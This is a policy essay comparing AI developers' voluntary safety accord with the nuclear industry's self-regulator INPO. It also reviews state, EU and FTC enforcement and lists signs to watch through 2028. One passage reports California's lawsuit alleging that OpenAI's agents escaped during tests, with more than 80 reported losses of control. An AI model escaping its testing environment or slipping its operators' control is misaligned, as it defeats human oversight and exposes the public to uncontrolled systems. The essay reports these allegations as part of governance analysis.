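The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest precedent for successful self-regulation in a dangerous industry. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shows the grades to the chief executives of all its members, but not to the public. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues who know about it and whose own businesses could suffer from an accident there.

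Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade. INPO probably contributed, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, shows how much the institute relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the commission had shown that it would close a reactor.

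Insurance added a financial penalty, because the companies' mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. Federal law can also require all reactor owners to help pay for an accident at one plant if the damages exceed that plant's own coverage. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how its peers run their reactors.

The White House accord copies INPO's emphasis on expert review but has no comparable regulator or insurer behind it. The Commerce Department suspended an Anthropic model under export controls in June 2026, so the federal government can stop a release. But no federal agency keeps permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants. INPO's founders also mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could tell each other about safety problems without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers sell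 to the same customers.

A closer copy of INPO would have the signatories inspect one another, share the findings among all six, and pay into a common fund for damage caused by any member's models. If companies with poor inspection results had to pay more, each would have a reason to fix its problems before an accident. But the industry would still need a regulator that could suspend work at a member that ignored the results.

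### The legal backstops now forming

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still chooses most of what it promises and can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with an explanation. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks.

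The European Union has larger penalties. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. For the most advanced models, the code covers risk assessment, security and incident reports, and generally calls for outside evaluation. Most leading American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

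In the United States, a broken pledge may also count as deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. The commission may also lack political support for such cases. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI.

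California is already testing a deception claim under state law. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

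California wants a court order, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during tests. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company reportedly seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or affected person as a violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the allegations.

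Deception cases may also lead lawyers to advise companies to make vaguer pledges and look less hard for incidents. A promise of constant human oversight exposes a company to a lawsuit more than a promise of "robust" controls, which is harder to prove false. A law that sets the minimum content of a pledge and requires incident reports, as California's partly does, reduces both problems.

### Signs to watch through 2028

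Six announcements of new auditors by December 31 would give an evaluator almost no information, because the prediction already includes easy, visible measures. The following signs are more informative.

| By when | Supports the prediction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Companies announce that they comply but publish no audit findings | Several publish auditors' reports that include serious failures |
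| End of 2027 | The companies' joint standards cover procedures only | The standards name a test result that stops a release, and an outsider who decides whether a model has reached it |
| End of 2027 | Auditors who criticize a company lose their contract or access | A company keeps such an auditor and gives it more access |
| End of 2028 | Companies relax a limit shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded it | A company holds back a profitable model because of an audit, while a rival sells a comparable one |

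The last row deserves the most weight because it involves losing business. A reasonable rule is to abandon the prediction if at least two of the six signatories have done this by the end of 2028 and published the audit finding that led to it. A single case might reflect an unusual chief executive or a model that was not ready to sell anyway.

If a company stops a release because a court or the European Commission ordered it to, that should not count, because the prediction is only about voluntary pledges.
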